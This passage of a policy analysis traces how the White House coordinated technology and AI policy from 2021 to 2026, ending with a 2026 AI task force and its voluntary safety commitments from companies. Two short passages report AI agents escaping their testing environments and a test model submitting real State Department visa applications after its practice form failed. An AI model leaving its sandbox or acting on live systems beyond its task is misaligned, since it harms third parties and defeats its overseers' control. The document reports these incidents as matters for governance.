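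Thirteen years after the 2007 law, the National Security Commission on AI still found no White House process that could weigh security, economic and scientific interests together. However, the council described in the law was designed for a somewhat different job. Its listed members include the heads of the Education and Labor departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Small Business Administration, but not the secretary of state or the national security advisor. Its default chair is a cabinet secretary, not a White House official.

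The National Space Council is a closer comparison for Bacon's design because the Vice President was also meant to chair it. Presidents left it idle even though it was established by statute.

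## What the White House did instead, 2021 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Trump spread the jobs intended for the council across existing offices, a few short-lived posts and, from October 2026, a temporary task force on AI. Neither put a Vice President in charge of technology strategy.

### A senior chair and a full-time lead

In March 2021, the month the commission delivered its final report, commission member Jason Matheny joined the White House as coordinator for technology and national security, with posts in both the NSC and OSTP. CNAS found the responsibilities of this joint job undefined.

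Matheny's work was close to what the commissioners had planned for their Assistant, but he ranked only as a deputy assistant to the President, which they had considered too junior. He also had no post in the NEC, so he had no formal authority over economic issues. He left in 2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a research organization.

Biden came closer to the proposed council in October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order created a White House AI Council under Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy. Its members included most of the cabinet and the heads of the NSC, NEC, OSTP and OMB. Vice President Kamala Harris's chief of staff was a member, but Harris herself was not.

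The AI Council coordinated AI policy across the government, including the many tasks that Biden's order gave to agencies. Unlike the council NSCAI proposed, it had no duty to write a yearly strategy and no responsibility for other technologies. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the council ended after less than 15 months.

Trump split the lead on AI between Michael Kratsios and David Sacks. Kratsios, the OSTP director, worked full time and held the rank of Assistant to the President. Sacks, a venture capitalist, became special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, a job the press called "AI czar." He was a special government employee, a status meant for people who work no more than 130 days a year. He held the job until March 2026, according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026).

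### Strategies and budgets

In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress directed the director of OSTP to write a national science and technology strategy every four years and send it to Congress. The House bill for the council would not have guaranteed that Congress saw the council's strategy. But AI changes a lot in four years, and the OSTP strategy would come from the office that NSCAI thought had the least influence over security.

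*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is closer to what the commissioners had in mind. Three days after taking office, Trump had ordered his advisers to write it within 180 days. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed it. It has more than 90 recommended actions on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, and it usually names the agencies responsible.

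The plan both promotes and protects American technology, as the council's strategy was supposed to. It recommends selling complete packages of American AI technology to allies while closing gaps in the export controls on chipmaking equipment. It also covers research and worker training. But its scope is limited to AI and the industries that supply it, whereas the council would have ranked AI against biotechnology, quantum computing and other fields. Trump's order called for a single plan with no yearly revision. The head of the NEC advised on the plan but did not sign it.

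Budget alignment stayed with OMB. In most years the directors of OMB and OSTP tell agencies in a joint memorandum which research to favor in their budget requests. The memorandum resembles the joint guidance CNAS recommended, except that it covers only research and the national security adviser doesn't sign it. The Trump administration's September 2025 memorandum listed AI and quantum science first.

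A priority list doesn't determine total funding. Earlier in 2025, Trump's budget request had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research, by more than half, while largely sparing AI and quantum science. Setting the budget meant weighing those two fields against the general science that trains their researchers. The council's members could have raised this tradeoff with the OMB director, but they could not have decided it.

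### Disputes over chips

The NSC, the NEC and OSTP sometimes worked together without a Technology Competitiveness Council. Two weeks after signing the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research, Biden created a steering council to oversee the spending. The heads of the three offices chaired it jointly, and the OMB director and several cabinet secretaries were members. It was much like the forum the commission wanted, but it covered only one law. Its task was also easier than the Technology Competitiveness Council's would have been, because Congress had already decided to spend the money.

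In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had explained the reasoning three weeks earlier at a summit held by Eric Schmidt's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies.

Biden's officials subsidized chips at home and restricted their export within two months of each other. This counts against the claim that the existing offices could not produce a combined policy. Sullivan's role fits the commissioners' prediction that an NSC-led process would lean toward export controls.

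A dispute over chip exports in Trump's second term went very differently. In April 2025 the chip designer Nvidia disclosed that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China, which effectively stopped the sales. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company announced that the government would grant the licenses. Trump said in August that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

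The commissioners had worried about this kind of direct appeal to the President. Their council might have prepared Trump better for the meeting but could not have prevented it.

### The proposal after the commission

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) repeated the recommendation for the council in a 2022 report, *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, and again in *Winning the Race for the Technology Stack of the Future*, a January 2025 memo written for the incoming Trump administration. The council is the first of the memo's five recommendations. SCSP wanted it in place within the administration's first 100 days, or by the end of April, but Trump did not create it.

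The memo keeps the council's name but changes much of the design. It proposes a body of "experts from government, industry, and academia" and mentions neither the Vice President nor an Assistant to run it. The council would have four tasks:

- forecast technology and look for gaps, partly through red-team analysis, in which analysts take the adversary's side
- develop and carry out a national technology strategy
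- set priorities for government research spending, together with companies and universities
- coordinate the agencies

SCSP's reasons changed too. Its staff had earlier complained of contradictory advice from rival White House offices. In the 2025 memo, they complained instead of fragmented infrastructure spending, red tape, weak security and officials distracted by daily crises. Those are arguments for better planning, which a stronger OSTP might provide as well as a new council would.

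Including outside members creates a problem that NSCAI had avoided by putting them in a separate advisory committee. A 1972 law generally requires groups that include outsiders and advise the President to have balanced membership and open most of their meetings to the public. Such groups normally only advise, so it is hard to see how SCSP's council would "execute" a strategy unless its outside members joined the government. Company executives would also help set priorities for public money that their firms might receive, and the memo includes no conflict-of-interest rules.

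Like SCSP, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wanted a new body. In 2024 it proposed a National Competitiveness Council.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. The name follows from an executive order he had signed five days earlier, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the same week, the heads of six companies had signed a voluntary accord with Trump on the safety of their models.

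Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads the task force. He has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

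Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Riley cites. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, advise from outside the government. The Vice President therefore sits on a body that a less senior official runs. Clayton's role also reverses the commission's plan, since its draft order left the intelligence director off the council.

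Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority and no budget. NSCAI's draft order would not have given the council statutory authority either, but it did provide for staff. Trump's announcement, as the Associated Press reported it, did not connect the task force with the commission's proposal.

| Feature | NSCAI's council | Super Intelligence Force |
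|---|---|---|
| Chair | Vice President | Director of national intelligence |
| Day-to-day lead | A full-time Assistant to the President | Four leaders who all have other jobs |
| Members | At least 16 cabinet and White House officials | The four leaders, plus Vance, Hegseth and Bessent |
| Subject | AI and other emerging technologies | AI |
| Term | No end date | 120 days |
| Main document | A technology strategy every year | One report on AI's risks and opportunities |
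| Budget role | Align agencies' budgets, in consultation with OMB | None announced |
| Reports to | President, through the Vice President | President and White House chief of staff |
| Outside advice | A committee of up to 16 people plus the Assistant | Two named advisers, and consultation with companies and the public |

Clayton's group has a much narrower job than the council would have had, but it also faces a trade-off. Its charter requires it to plan for AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture."

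In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Curi (2026) described a Cabinet divided over where to strike that balance, which the task force has to reconcile. Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary review of new models. Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition among the leading companies. Kupor played down the split and told Curi that everyone agreed "we need to win."

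Here the Treasury secretary wants more oversight and one of the Pentagon's senior technology officials is skeptical, whereas the commissioners expected security officials to favor restrictions and economic officials to resist them. The comparison is imperfect, because the commissioners were mostly thinking of trade with rivals and the task force deals with safety at American companies. Still, it suggests that officials' own views can matter as much as the office they work in. A neutral forum might help with that kind of disagreement, but it can't end it.

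Ferguson's role creates another conflict. The task force he helps to lead depends on cooperation from OpenAI and Anthropic, but his FTC is investigating both companies over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, Stan reported.

### The task force's work up to December 2026

The task force's first action followed an accident at Anthropic. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

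The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on October 15, which started the 120-day countdown. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the members also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the control of AI models.

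The leaders then divided up the work. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael took on the design of a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents, while Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, would run a working group on the companies' accord. Kupor planned to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries. The members did not discuss new laws or rules. They warned companies against late reporting, which they said they would not tolerate, but any penalty would have to come from an agency with powers of its own. Kupor told Curi that the group might recommend that several agencies share responsibility for regulating AI.

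In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, predicted that Clayton would let the companies do much of the regulating themselves, through a self-regulatory organization like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Clayton supervised that organization while at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen warned that nobody would trust six companies to define safety and judge their own compliance. He wanted a national laboratory or similar research center to help choose what to measure, and a government overseer to hear complaints from public-interest groups.

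In early November a separate question arose about who controls the Commerce Department's AI experts. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the department's AI safety center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. NSCAI's draft order included protection for departments' lines of authority, which informal arrangements like this one lack. But these arrangements also show that a White House can draw on a department's staff without a formal council.

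The task force produced its most concrete results on December 3, when its leaders and Kratsios met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

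The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The task force's 120-day term ends around February 12, less than two weeks after the board reviews are due. Unless Trump extends it, some other office will have to check whether the companies kept their commitments.
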